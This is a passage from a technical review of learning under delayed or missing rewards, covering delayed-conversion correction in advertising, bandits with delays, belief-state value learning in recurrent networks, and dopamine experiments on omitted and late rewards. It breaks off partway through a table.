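Yasui and colleagues keep the labels as they stand on the day of training but change how much each one counts, which avoids specifying a delay curve. A positive example gets the weight P(C = 1 | x) / P(Y = 1 | x), where C is the final outcome and Y is the label so far. A negative example gets P(C = 0 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x). For the first job with a five-minute window, the weights are 0.9/0.45 = 2 for each reward and 0.1/0.55 ≈ 0.18 for each empty job. The 45 rewards then count as 90 and the 55 empty jobs as 10, which matches the expected final outcomes.

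Computing these weights directly would require the conversion rate that the system is trying to learn. Yasui and colleagues instead estimate them from past data. They choose a cutoff date a week before the actual training date, label every click as it would have been labeled at the cutoff, and compare those labels with what has happened since. A model trained on this comparison predicts how likely a label is to be correct, given the click's features and age. This method treats labels as final after one more week, although by Li and colleagues' figures a fifth of Criteo conversions take longer than that. Even so, shortening the gap to as little as one day made little difference to the results.

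The weighted model's average log loss on Criteo data was 0.3928 (lower is better), compared with 0.3989 for Chapelle's model and 0.4076 for a model that ignored delays. It also trained in about 2 hours instead of 140. In a 14-day live test covering about a million ad impressions, the weighted model produced 31 per cent more conversions than the company's existing model and spent 28 per cent more. The existing model had ignored delays, so it underestimated conversion rates and bid too little.

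The probability of seeing a conversion in time also varies from person to person, since decisive buyers convert sooner. Saito, Morishita and Yasui (2020), in *Dual Learning Algorithm for Delayed Conversions*, treat the observed conversion rate as the product of the true rate and the probability that a conversion has shown up yet. They estimate the two in turn, using the current estimate of each to correct the other. Alternating alone can't solve the identifiability problem, because doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the product unchanged. They tested the method only on artificial data. In simulations with 100,000 clicks, Chapelle's model did better when the delays were exponential. When the delays followed a normal distribution, the alternating method did clearly better with up to two days of data, but its lead mostly disappeared at four days.

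#### Correcting false negatives as they come in

Ktena and colleagues studied clicks instead of purchases, using a model that trains continuously. The system immediately adds every advertisement to the training data as a negative example, then adds a second copy as a positive if the user clicks later. If 100 advertisements eventually get 20 clicks, the training data contains 100 negatives and 20 positives, so the model learns a click rate of b = 20/120, or about 0.167. The formula b/(1 − b) converts this to the actual rate of 0.2. Alternatively, the system can weight the examples during training, using the model's current estimate.

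Neither version requires a delay model, but both are accurate only if positives arrive at the same rate as the false negatives they correct. After a sudden rise in traffic, the estimate will be too low until clicks arrive at the matching rate.

In offline tests with a deep network and 668 million Twitter examples, plain training lowered cross-entropy by 7.8 per cent compared with always predicting the average click rate. Chapelle's model lowered it by 12.1 per cent and the b/(1 − b) correction by 13.6 per cent. In a week of live tests that ignored advertisers' budgets, the two correction methods raised revenue per thousand requests by about 55 per cent over plain training. A third method, which partly reverses the earlier negative update whenever a click arrives, did equally well offline but became unstable after two days of live use.

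The results on Criteo's data are harder to reconcile. With a simple logistic regression, Ktena and colleagues found almost no difference between Chapelle's model and plain training, while Yasui and colleagues found a clear one. The age of the clicks may explain the disagreement. Yasui and colleagues trained on three weeks of data at a time, so no click was more than three weeks old. Ktena and colleagues trained on 15.5 million examples at once, and most of those probably had time to convert.

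Li and colleagues found that simply waiting for a well-chosen period before labelling each click worked as well as or better than every earlier correction method they tested on Criteo's log and two datasets from the Chinese company Tencent. Only their own method did better. It trains separate predictors for a conversion within 1, 7, 14, 21 and 30 days, each using only clicks old enough for that period to have passed. Another model learns how much weight to give each predictor by comparing their past predictions with those of a model trained on complete labels.

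### Choosing actions while results are outstanding

An advertising system also chooses which advertisement to show next, and that choice determines what data it gets. The standard model is a bandit problem, in which the learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions and the situation never changes. The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected reward that the learner loses by not always choosing the best action.

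In the model of Vernade and colleagues, action k leads to a conversion with unknown probability θₖ. The learner knows the distribution of delays, which is the same for all actions. Every conversion eventually appears in the uncensored version of the model, but in the censored version, conversions that take more than m rounds never appear.

The learner estimates each θₖ by dividing the number of conversions it has seen by the sum of F(age) over all the times it chose that action. It adds a margin for uncertainty and chooses the action with the highest total, so that it returns to actions it has little evidence about. Delays widen the margin. If the sum of F(age) is half the number of choices, the margin is twice as wide as it would be without delays.

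Vernade and colleagues prove that, without censoring, delays don't change how fast regret must grow in the long run. It still grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. With censoring, the problem is as hard as one with immediate feedback in which every conversion probability is multiplied by F(m). Their upper bound on regret for the margin-based method is proportional to 1/F(m), so it doubles when half the conversions never appear.

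Ignoring the latest m rounds works as well as the corrected method in the long run, but the learner has no usable data for the first m rounds. In simulations with 10,000 rounds, an average delay of 500 and a cut-off of m = 1,000, it lost much more reward early on than the corrected method and took a long time to catch up.

#### When delays differ between actions

If all actions have the same delays, a cut-off reduces their observed rates by the same factor. The estimates are too low, but the best action still looks best. When delays differ, the best action can look worse than another. Suppose action A earns a reward with probability 0.9, spread evenly over ten minutes, and action B earns one with probability 0.6, always within five minutes. With a five-minute window, A's observed rate is 0.45 and B's is 0.6, so the learner prefers the worse action. Manegueu and colleagues note that this is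 a realistic worry in advertising, where expensive products tend to earn more and take longer to sell.

The PatientBandits algorithm doesn't require the learner to know the delay distributions. It assumes only that, for every action, the share of rewards still outstanding after m rounds is at most m^(−α), for a known positive α. With α = 0.5, up to a tenth may be outstanding after 100 rounds, and with α = 0.25, up to about a third. The algorithm records missing rewards as zeros and compensates by adding an extra margin to each action's estimate. After an action has been chosen n times, this margin is 2/n^α when α is below 0.5. For α = 0.25 it is still 0.2 after 10,000 choices, so for a very long time the learner keeps trying an action that looks poor.

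Some of that patience is unavoidable. When the gaps between actions are fixed, the regret of PatientBandits eventually grows logarithmically, as it would without delays. But Manegueu and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds T, some two-action problem gives every algorithm a regret of at least T^(1−α)/8. For a million rounds and α = 0.25, that is almost 4,000. They also show that, in general, an algorithm must know α in advance to keep the same guarantee over a limited number of rounds.

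#### When delays depend on the reward

A delay can also depend on how the action turned out, which makes learning harder, as Lancewicki and colleagues (2021) show in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*. If results of 0 arrive sooner than results of 1, the results seen so far contain too many zeros, and the best action can look worse than another. *Contextual Linear Bandits with Delay as Payoff* (2025) describes medical problems in which the delay equals the reward. If the reward is how long a patient survives after treatment, the best results take the longest to arrive.

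One cautious approach is to estimate a range instead of a single value. To compute an action's upper bound, *Merit-based Fair Combinatorial Semi-Bandit with Unrestricted Feedback Delays* (2024) counts every outstanding reward as 1, the maximum. If 100 jobs have produced 45 rewards and 55 are still open, the upper figure is 1. Counting the open jobs as 0 gives 0.45. These are the same limits that the five-minute window placed on p, so using this method amounts to accepting that the data can't narrow the range any further.

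In linear bandits, an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features, so the learner can apply what it learns about one action to others. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) finds that delays in these problems reduce performance about as much as in ordinary bandits if they depend only on the action. When delays depend on the loss, the reduction necessarily grows with the number of features.

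Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, allows delays that depend on the reward and may be infinite, and the learner can't tell which round a report came from. The learner can still do well even if the best action never produces a report, because it optimistically treats an unreported action as worth choosing. How much the delays hurt performance depends on how soon reports arrive from the worse actions. To reject an action that is worse by Δ, the learner needs about a 1 − cΔ share of that action's reports, where c is a setting between 0 and 1. With Δ = 0.2 and c = 0.5, it needs about 90 per cent of them.

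### How many examples a delay costs

Late labels also reduce the amount of usable data. Researchers usually estimate that amount by multiplying the number of examples by q(W), the share of labels that arrive within the observation window W. Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, argues that this method ignores useful evidence, because a label's absence is also informative. For example, a user who has bought nothing for a week is less likely to buy at all.

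Gaikwad replaces q(W) with the effective coverage

η(W) = I(Z; Y | X) / H(Y | X)

H(Y | X) is the entropy of the label Y given the features X, which measures how uncertain the learner is before it waits. I(Z; Y | X) is the average amount of that uncertainty that Z removes. Z is what the learner observes within the window, either the label or its absence. The delay complexity dimension is d/η(W), where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. d is the largest number of points that the classifiers can divide into two groups in every possible way, which is 3 for straight lines in a plane.

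The earlier jobs show how far η and q can differ. For the job with p = 0.9 and a five-minute window, q is 0.45 but η is only about 0.20. The learner starts out 90 per cent sure of a reward. After five minutes without one, it is 82 per cent sure, and so less certain of the outcome than when it started. When p is 0.05, only 2.5 per cent of jobs produce a reward within the window, yet η is about 0.41, because each minute without a reward strengthens the learner's existing belief that none is coming.

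The main theorem is a lower bound. For a range of delay patterns, Gaikwad constructs a problem in which any learner needs at least

n ≥ c (d + log(1/δ)) / (η(W) ε²)

examples to come within ε of the best classifier's error rate with probability 1 − δ, where c is a constant. Halving η doubles the number of examples needed, and halving ε quadruples it.

It is less certain whether a learner can achieve this rate. The matching upper bound applies to a learner that already knows the exact probability of each label when none has arrived. For the two jobs with the same data, the learner can't find out that probability from inside the window. The upper bound also depends on q(W) instead of η(W). The two bounds agree for the constructed problems because their labels are nearly balanced, which limits η to about 2.5 times q. When positive labels are rare, as in advertising, η can be much larger than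 q, and Gaikwad leaves open whether any learner can take full advantage of the difference.

The simulations are encouraging within these limits, although the learner was given the true delay parameters. Gaikwad kept q at 0.5 and varied how strongly the delay depended on the label. The learner needed 1.87 times as many examples with the least informative delays as with the most informative. The new measure predicted 1.73 times as many, and the old one predicted no difference.

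The test on real data used the Criteo log, which has about 16 million clicks and a maximum delay of 30 days. As the window grew from 12 hours to 30 days, the information about the final label rose from 0.24 to 0.52 nats (a unit of information), out of a total uncertainty of about 0.53 nats. Effective coverage therefore rose from about 0.45 to 0.98. With short windows, a classifier that treated missing conversions as negatives scored about two points lower on AUC, a measure of how well it ranks clicks, than one trained on the final labels. Weighting the examples closed part of this gap at shorter windows, and the gap was gone at 30 days.

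These figures confirm that a missing conversion is informative, but they don't test the theorem's prediction about sample size. They also fall in the range where the theory is incomplete. A total uncertainty of 0.53 nats corresponds to a conversion rate of about 22 per cent. Since 60 per cent of conversions arrive within a day, at most 13 per cent of clicks can have converted within 12 hours. Effective coverage at that point is more than three times q.

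Gaikwad also considers a learner that can request some labels early, within a budget. The proposed rule picks examples whose labels are unlikely to arrive in time and on which the remaining plausible classifiers disagree. In simulations it did better than random selection at every budget. Random selection is still useful, though, because it needs no model of the delay. If the learner could look up the final outcomes of a random sample of jobs, it would see that about 90 per cent of the first kind had earned a reward and about 45 per cent of the second, even though the two kinds look identical for the first five minutes.

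## How does a learner set a value while it waits, when it cannot see the true state?

A learner that has the probability that a reward is still coming must still turn it into a value for waiting, and revise that value after every minute without a reward.

### Giving values to beliefs

In the running example, nine jobs in ten earn a reward within ten minutes. When a job ends, there are eleven possible hidden states: the reward is due in minute 1, minute 2 and so on up to minute 10, or it isn't coming. A learner that could see the hidden state could easily set the value. With a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, the value would be 1 if the reward were due in the next minute, 0.9 if it were due in the minute after that, and so on, or 0 if no reward were coming.

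Since the learner can't see the state, it averages these values over its belief:

V(b) = Σ b(s) V(s)

For example, after eight minutes without a reward, 28 of every 100 jobs are still waiting. Nine of these are due a reward in minute 9 and another nine in minute 10, so the value of waiting is (9 × 1 + 9 × 0.9) / 28, or about 0.61.

A learner that doesn't know the values of the hidden states can learn them by temporal differences. It gives each state a weight w(s), which stands in for V(s), and does the following every minute:

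1. Update the belief from b to b′ by Bayes' rule, whether or not a reward has arrived.
2. Compute the prediction error δ = r + γV(b′) − V(b).
3. Change each weight w(s) by ηδb(s), so that the states it thought more likely get more of the correction.

Suppose all the weights are 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and a reward arrives in minute 9, so the error is 1. The weights for "due in the next minute" and "due in two minutes" each rise by 0.032. The weight for "not coming" rises by 0.036, even though the reward has ruled that state out. Later jobs that earn nothing bring the "not coming" weight back down.

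A weighted average is enough here because the learner has nothing to decide. In the earlier medical example, the learner must choose between treating the patient, which is worth 2b − 1 when the probability of disease is b, and leaving the patient alone, which is worth 0. The value of the better choice is 0 up to b = 0.5 and then rises, so one weight per hidden state can't represent it.

### How surprising is a late reward?

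Suppose first that every job earns its reward. Before minute 1, the value is the average of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on down to 0.9⁹, which is about 0.65. A reward in minute 1 gives an error of 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. Each minute without a reward brings the reward closer and raises the value. By the start of minute 10 the value is 1, and the reward gives no error.

If only nine jobs in ten earn a reward, the value starts at 0.9 × 0.65, or 0.59, and a reward in minute 1 gives an error of 0.41. After nine minutes without a reward, the chance of one has fallen to 9/19, so the value is 0.47 and a reward in minute 10 gives an error of 0.53.

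| Minute | Error if the reward arrives (all jobs rewarded) | Error if the minute is empty (all jobs rewarded) | Error if the reward arrives (nine in ten rewarded) | Error if the minute is empty (nine in ten rewarded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | −0.04 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.36 | −0.05 |
| 7 | 0.14 | −0.05 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| 9 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.39 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0 | Cannot happen | 0.53 | −0.47 |

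A reward therefore produces a smaller prediction error in the last minute than in the first if it is certain to come, and a larger one if it might never come. In the uncertain case, the error falls until minute 7, because the approaching reward raises the value more than growing doubt lowers it, and then rises. Without discounting, only the doubt would affect the value, and the error would rise from 0.1 in minute 1 to 0.53 in minute 10.

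### The older scheme: a value for every moment

An older way to handle delays gives every moment after a cue its own value. *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty* describes the standard version, the complete serial compound, which splits each cue into on-off features, one for each time step after it. In the running example, the end of the job is the cue, and the learner keeps separate values for one minute later, two minutes later and so on.

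The problem is that the count continues after the reward arrives, so each value averages over jobs that are still waiting and jobs that have already had their reward. If every job earns a reward, each minute brings an average reward of 0.1. Once the values have settled, a reward gives an error of 0.9 in any minute, and an empty minute gives −0.1, even long after the reward came. If nine jobs in ten earn a reward, the errors are 0.91 and −0.09. Early and late rewards therefore give the same error, and the errors barely differ between jobs that always earn a reward and jobs that earn one nine times in ten.

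In *Timing and Partial Observability in the Dopamine System*, Daw, Courville and Touretzky criticize earlier models of dopamine neurons, brain cells whose firing resembles a prediction error, for both problems. For example, these models predict a false disappointment after an early reward, but recordings from animals did not show one.

One fix is for the learner to stop counting time when the reward arrives. This works perfectly in the running example, because the belief depends only on how many empty minutes have passed, and the learner can store a separate value for each count. But Daw and colleagues point out that such a rule would prevent an animal from learning that one cue predicts a series of rewards, since the first reward would cancel the prediction of the others. They conclude that what the learner should remember depends on the task, so it needs a model of the task.

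### The semi-Markov model

Their own model is a partially observable semi-Markov process, which stays in each hidden state for a variable length of time and then jumps to another. A simple conditioning experiment needs only two states, the wait between cue and reward and the wait between reward and next cue. The learner's internal model consists of three functions:

- Q gives the probability of each possible next state.
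- D gives the probability of each length of stay in a state.
- O gives the probability of each observation on entering a state.

The learner can observe something only when the process jumps, and some jumps are silent. An omitted reward is a silent jump from waiting for the reward to waiting for the next cue. At every time step the learner does three things:

1. For each state s, it computes βₛ, the probability that the process has just left s, given everything observed up to and including the latest moment. To do so, it adds up all the times at which the process could have entered s, weighted by how likely each length of stay is.
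2. It works out what leaving s now is worth, E[γ^τ](r + E[V(s′)]), where τ is the time spent in s and s′ is the next state.
3. It changes V(s) in proportion to δₛ = βₛ(E[γ^τ](r + E[V(s′)]) − V(s)).

β takes the latest observation into account, so when a reward shows which state the process has just left, the reward changes the value of that state. The simpler belief method above used the belief from before the reward, so some of the credit went to "not coming".

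If the reward comes early, the learner infers that the hidden state changed early and expects nothing more from that cue, so the lack of a reward later does not produce a negative prediction error. If no reward comes, the learner grows more confident that the state has changed without a visible sign, and this produces a negative prediction error. Daw and colleagues sketch a proof that the learned values converge on the correct ones when the learner's internal model matches the world.

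The model treats late rewards differently from the table because V(s) is the value at the moment the process *enters* s. Suppose every job earns its reward and nothing follows it. Under this model's discounting, a reward counts as 0.9 in minute 1 and about 0.35 in minute 10, and V(s) is the average over all ten minutes, 0.59. The error is therefore +0.31 in minute 1 and −0.24 in minute 10, and it is negative from minute 6 on, even though the reward was certain to come. Daw and colleagues note that splitting each state by the time already spent in it would let the error fall to zero but no lower, as in the table.

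The two schemes also learn at different speeds. If every interval in an experiment doubles, the older scheme has twice as many moments to learn about, while the semi-Markov model still has two states. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* adds that in a chain of time steps the error moves back one step at a time, as it did in the earlier ten-room corridor example, but in a semi-Markov model it jumps back over the whole interval at once.

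All this depends on Q, D and O, which Daw and colleagues take as given. They assume only that the internal model is slightly imprecise, with some spread in the expected reward time and a small probability for events that should never happen. A later paper, *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, uses the framework to model rats on an odour task. It similarly treats the observation and transition functions as known, on the grounds that the rats had been trained extensively.

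### Learning what to remember from value alone

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, asked whether a learner could manage without a built-in model. They used a recurrent neural network, which keeps a list of numbers z as its memory and updates it at each step from the previous list and the new observation o:

zₜ = f(zₜ₋₁, oₜ)

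Vₜ = w · zₜ

A belief update has the same form, but Bayes' rule determines f. In this "Value RNN", training adjusts both f and the weights w to reduce the squared prediction error. The network receives no information about the hidden states and is trained only to predict value.

The simulated tasks follow experiments on mice by Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine reward prediction errors reflect hidden-state inference across time*. An odour comes 1.2 to 2.8 seconds before a reward. In Task 1 every trial has a reward, while in Task 2 one trial in ten omits it. Hennig and colleagues divided time into steps of 200 milliseconds, which gave 25 hidden states, and trained twelve networks of 50 units on each task.

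After training, the networks' prediction errors were nearly identical to those of a learner with the true beliefs. The errors shrank for later rewards in Task 1 and grew in Task 2. The networks' memories matched the beliefs less closely. The best linear mapping from the networks' activity to the true beliefs explained 61 per cent of the beliefs' variance in Task 1 and 67 per cent in Task 2, compared with 38 and 41 per cent before training.

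The running example suggests why training a network on value alone would teach it only part of the belief. When nine jobs in ten earn a reward, the value is 0.61 after both one empty minute and eight, but the chance of a reward is 0.89 after one and 0.64 after eight. One more empty minute changes the values to 0.63 and 0.47, respectively. The network therefore has to remember the difference between the two moments, even though their values are the same, but it can discard anything that never affects a later value. Hennig and colleagues found that networks with only two units could estimate the values in Task 2, but their activity resembled the 25-part belief much less than that of larger networks did.

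They also tried networks whose memory stayed at its random starting weights, so that training changed only w. With a suitable starting scale, these networks estimated value nearly as well as the trained ones, and a linear mapping could recover beliefs from them too. But the effect of an odour lasted much longer in the untrained networks. In Task 2, the true belief returns to its resting state 15 steps after an odour if no reward comes. The trained networks returned to rest at about the right time, while the untrained ones took around 200 steps. Being able to read beliefs out of a network is therefore weak evidence that it has *learned* the hidden structure of its task.

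*Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (Wang, He and Jin, 2026) tested frozen, or untrained, memories on harder problems, using two common types of recurrent network with about a million parameters. In one test, the learner had to recall a single bit at the end of an episode. The better type was always right at delays of up to 512 steps when trained and 256 when frozen. Across 18 settings of a memory benchmark, freezing made no real difference to that type, which scored 0.464 frozen and 0.458 trained, but it lowered the other type's score by about 11 per cent. Training still adjusted the layers between and after the memory units, so the frozen networks were not entirely random. When Wang and colleagues also froze the layers between the memory units, the better type's score fell from 0.464 to 0.392.

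#### Learning without going back in time

Hennig and colleagues trained their networks by backpropagation through time, which works backwards through a stored sequence to find how each connection contributed to each error. The method also needs the current value weights w to calculate how to change the memory. A brain probably can't work backwards through a stored sequence like this. It probably can't use the value weights this way either, because they would sit in different synapses from the ones that have to change.

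Tsurumi, Kato and colleagues (2025) removed both requirements in *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network*. Their network updates at every step, looking back only one step, and replaces w in the memory's update with a list of fixed random numbers, c. c is a usable substitute because w tends to line up with it during training. After a positive error, w moves towards the network's current activity. The same error changes the memory's connections so that, on later trials, the activity in that situation will shift roughly in the direction of c. Over many trials, w therefore comes to point partly in the direction of c.

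In the simplified tasks used by Tsurumi and colleagues, the reward came either two or four steps after a cue. The first task always gave a reward, and the second omitted it on 40 per cent of trials. In the first task, a perfect learner would have no error for the late reward. In the second, after no early reward, it would expect the late reward with a probability of only 3/7, so the late reward should be more surprising than the early one. In 100 simulations of networks with 12 units, the average errors showed both patterns, although the effect was small in the first task. Networks with an untrained memory did not reproduce the patterns well. The team also tested a version in which the activity, w and c had to be non-negative, as firing rates and these synapses are. In this version, w and c pointed in roughly similar directions from the start. It needed 20 units to show the two patterns,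 but on a simpler task with a fixed delay it generally estimated values more accurately than the unconstrained version.

The delays were short, at most six half-second steps, and the values became less accurate as the delays grew. Tsurumi and colleagues judged the networks by their values and prediction errors, so the results don't show how closely the networks' memories matched true beliefs.

### Testing whether a memory hides something

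A learner that builds its own memory needs to check whether that memory leaves out anything important. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, propose a test that needs no knowledge of the hidden states. One-step temporal-difference learning (λ = 0) assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant, while Monte Carlo learning (λ = 1) just averages the returns. If the assumption holds, both converge to the same values. The λ-discrepancy is the size of the difference between the action values learned with two settings of λ.

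Their example is a T-shaped maze. The first square is blue or red with equal probability, and its colour indicates whether the learner should turn up or down at the far end. The learner sees only the colour of its current square. Suppose it always turns up, which earns 1 after blue and 0 after red, and rewards are not discounted. Monte Carlo learning gives blue a value of 1 and red a value of 0. The one-step learner gives the junction a value of 0.5, because the junction looks the same after either colour, and passes that value back to both colours. The discrepancy between the two methods is therefore 0.5 at each starting square. If the learner remembers the first colour, it can distinguish the two cases at the junction, and the discrepancy disappears.

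A learner that tossed a coin to choose between turning up and down would get 0.5 from both methods and miss the problem. Allen and colleagues prove that if any policy reveals a discrepancy, almost all policies do. But in some tasks no policy reveals one. In their Parity Check example, the learner sees two colours in a row, and the correct turn depends on whether they match. The average return after either colour alone is zero, so the two methods always agree, even though a learner without memory can't do better than chance. Slightly changing the probabilities of the starting states exposes the problem.

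In the running example, where nine jobs in ten are rewarded, the test that compares one-step learning with Monte Carlo also misses a case. A clock that stops when the reward arrives correctly gives no discrepancy. A learner with no clock, which sees only that it is waiting and gives up after minute 10, gets a value of 0.60 from one-step learning and 0.63 from Monte Carlo, so the test detects that something is missing. But the older scheme's clock, which keeps running after the reward, gives no discrepancy even though it hides whether the reward has already come. Each minute leads to the next whether or not the reward has come, so both methods arrive at the same average over rewarded and unrewarded jobs.

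Allen and colleagues also use the discrepancy for training, by giving a recurrent network two value estimates with different λ and adding the squared difference between them to the training loss. On four large tasks, including versions of Battleship and Pac-Man with limited vision, this method's final performance, averaged over 30 runs, was significantly better than that of the same method with one value estimate. In the larger of two RockSample tasks, where the learner has to remember which rocks it has already sampled, the learner with one value estimate quickly learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved on that.

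Another option is to keep the incomplete memory and bootstrap less. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) analyses this exactly for a small control problem. The learner's excess cost hardly changed as λ rose to 0.95, then disappeared by 0.99. With almost no discounting, that last increase extends the average stretch of observed outcomes from about 20 steps to about 100. The paper concludes that no value of λ is safe in itself, because the result depends on how that stretch compares with the environment's memory.

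### The cost of beliefs, and what happens when the states are wrong

The computation needed for exact beliefs grows quickly with the number of jobs a learner is waiting on. With ten jobs, each in one of eleven hidden states, it needs a probability for each of about 26 billion combinations. If the jobs are independent, it can track them separately with 110 probabilities. If the same client pays for all ten, one late payment is evidence about the others, so tracking them separately is no longer exact.

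An approximate belief has to leave out some information, and accuracy alone is a poor guide to what can be left out. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares ways of summarising a belief, stored as a set of weighted samples, on eight tasks. Summaries that allowed the belief to be reconstructed well were not necessarily good for choosing actions. Training the summary for a particular task helped a lot when it kept the information that mattered for decisions, but could do harm when it discarded the uncertainty a learner needs to recognise when to gather more information. A full belief is also sufficient for any goal in the same environment, as Hennig and colleagues note, so an animal could use one belief to look for water when thirsty and food when hungry. A value-trained memory may lack this advantage.

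A learner with wrong beliefs can still learn the right values. Suppose a learner assumes that every job earns a reward, when only nine in ten do. After nine empty minutes, it is certain that the reward is due in the next minute. The reward then arrives only 9 times in 19, so the weight for "due in the next minute" settles at 0.47 instead of 1. The weight for "due in two minutes" settles at 0.75, and the average of the two is 0.61, the correct value after eight empty minutes. The learner's values are right for the whole ten minutes, although its beliefs are wrong and its weights no longer match their labels. This fits a suggestion by Daw and colleagues that an animal with a model of the world might still learn values from experience because parts of the model may be poorly specified.

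The compensation stops after minute 10. If no reward has come by then, the learner has observed something it considers impossible, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. Hennig and colleagues point out the same problem in Task 1, where a learner that has never experienced an omitted reward could go back to expecting an odour or keep waiting for the reward forever. Most of their twelve Task 1 networks drifted back to the resting state, at very different speeds, but two had a second stable state in which they kept waiting. Giving unexpected events a small probability, as Daw and colleagues do, avoids the division by zero.

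More experience can't correct the values if the assumed states merge situations that differ. A learner might assume that the reward always comes and is as likely to arrive in the next minute as in any other. Its belief then never changes during the wait, so, like the learner with no clock, it learns a single value of 0.60 for every minute. If someone offered it 0.5 at the start of minute 10 to abandon the job, it would refuse, although waiting is worth only 0.47.

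## What do animal and human experiments show about omitted and late rewards?

An animal waiting for food has the same problem as the learner in the running example. Researchers can't observe its values or beliefs directly, so they infer them from behaviour, such as how much a mouse licks a spout before any water comes. They also use the activity of dopamine neurons, which release the chemical dopamine in parts of the brain that help select actions.

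### The pause when a reward fails to come

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys as they learned to expect a reward about one second after a cue. Early in training, the neurons fired a burst when the reward arrived. After training, the burst came at the cue, and the response to the reward was much smaller. When the experimenters left out the reward, the neurons briefly paused at the time it usually came.

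The temporal-difference formula gives the same pattern. If a reward of 1 always follows the cue and there is no discounting, the value during the wait is 1. An unexpected cue raises the value from 0 to 1, so the error is +1. The error is then 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 if the reward arrives and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 if it is omitted. The pause is the strongest evidence of the match because nothing happens in the outside world at that moment. A neuron that responded only to rewards would not pause then, so the pause must reflect a prediction about when the reward was due.

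Other experiments support this interpretation. Dopamine responses to a cue grow with the reward it predicts, and responses to the reward shrink as the animal comes to expect it. When researchers artificially activated dopamine neurons at the time of an expected reward, animals later responded more to the cue that preceded the reward, as expected after a positive prediction error.

The neurons' timing is less exact than in the formula. The pause can last up to a second, and the response to a fully predictable reward is larger after a long wait than after a short one. Both findings suggest an internal clock that becomes less precise as time passes. In 1998, Hollerman and Schultz sometimes gave the reward half a second early or late, and the neurons responded more strongly than when it came on time. After an early reward, the neurons did not pause at the usual time, which Daw and colleagues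 explained with hidden states.

### Late rewards that might not come

When the delay varies but the reward always comes, dopamine neurons tend to respond less to later rewards. Researchers had explained this with the hazard rate, the chance that a reward comes now given that it hasn't come yet. In 2017, Starkweather and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds when the reward may not come at all.

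They used the two odour tasks described earlier, one that gave a reward on every trial and one that gave it on nine trials in ten, and recorded 387 neurons in seven mice. To identify the dopamine neurons, they made them sensitive to light and looked for cells that fired promptly after a flash. In the task that always gave a reward, the 30 dopamine neurons responded less when the reward came later, and the effect of delay was clear (F = 5.56, P = 0.000002). F compares the variation between delays with the leftover variation, and is around 1 when delay has no effect. In the task that sometimes omitted the reward, the neurons responded more when it came later. The errors in the running example differ between the two tasks in the same way.

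In *Medial prefrontal cortex shapes dopamine reward prediction errors under state uncertainty*, Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida (2018) repeated the experiment in new mice.

They trained four mice on each task, with nine possible delays that clustered around two seconds. On some days they also injected a drug that silenced much of one side of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The table shows how the dopamine response to the reward changed as the delay grew. Its last two columns give the number of neurons that individually showed a statistically significant trend.

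| Task | Prefrontal cortex | Dopamine neurons | Overall trend | F | Falling | Rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rewarded | Normal | 42 | Fell | 12.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Always rewarded | Silenced | 42 | Fell | 11 | 16 | 2 |
| Nine in ten rewarded | Normal | 41 | Rose | 3.7 | 1 | 9 |
| Nine in ten rewarded | Silenced | 47 | No clear trend | 0.69 | 9 | 7 |

With the cortex working normally, both trends from 2017 reappeared. The rise is the weaker of the two, and most single neurons were too noisy to show it, although 29 of the 41 tended upward.

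Late rewards could be surprising because the mouse increasingly doubts that one is coming, as in the running example, but an imprecise sense of time could have the same effect. The experiment therefore included another odour whose reward, if it came, always arrived after 2.8 seconds. The neurons responded significantly less to that reward than to one that arrived after the same wait following an odour with a variable delay, so the length of the wait can't be the whole explanation.

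These trends are evidence against the older scheme, in which the clock keeps running after the reward. But a clock that stops at the reward and the value-trained networks described earlier can both produce the same trends, so they don't show that mice apply Bayes' rule.

There is some evidence that silencing the medial prefrontal cortex did more than disrupt the mice's timing. Mice need to keep time in both tasks, so a loss of timing alone should have affected both, but only the task with uncertain rewards changed. Starkweather and colleagues conclude that this part of the cortex passes on information about the hidden state. The evidence is moderate, since a direct comparison of the trends with and without the drug gave P = 0.038. The mice could also still predict rewards to some extent. Their neurons responded to expected water only about 55 per cent as strongly as to unexpected water, and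 their licking did not change.

Damage to another region, the hippocampus, reduced the response to omitted rewards. In *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, rats chose between two wells while the experimenters changed the timing or number of rewards without warning. In undamaged rats, 13 of 44 reward-responsive dopamine neurons reacted significantly to unexpected rewards and 7 to omitted ones. In rats with damage on the recorded side, the counts were 5 and 2 out of 66. These neurons still responded differently to odours that predicted better and worse rewards. A model fitted both results if rats with the damage knew where they were within a trial but not which block of trials they were in.

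### One cue with two reward sizes

A reward can also come on time but be smaller than expected. The animal then has to decide whether its estimate was wrong or its situation has changed. Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018), in *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, trained 11 mice with a single odour that came before either 1 or 10 microlitres of sugar water. The amount stayed the same within each block of five trials, and a tone marked the start of each block without indicating the amount. Once the mice knew the task, the experimenters occasionally inserted blocks of 2, 4, 6 or 8 microlitres.

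Suppose one learner has a single value for the odour, the average of 5.5. Another knows that there are small and big blocks, and after the first trial it is certain that it is in whichever kind is closer. On the second trial, their prediction errors would be:

| Reward in microlitres | Error with a single value | Error with two kinds of block |
|---|---|---|
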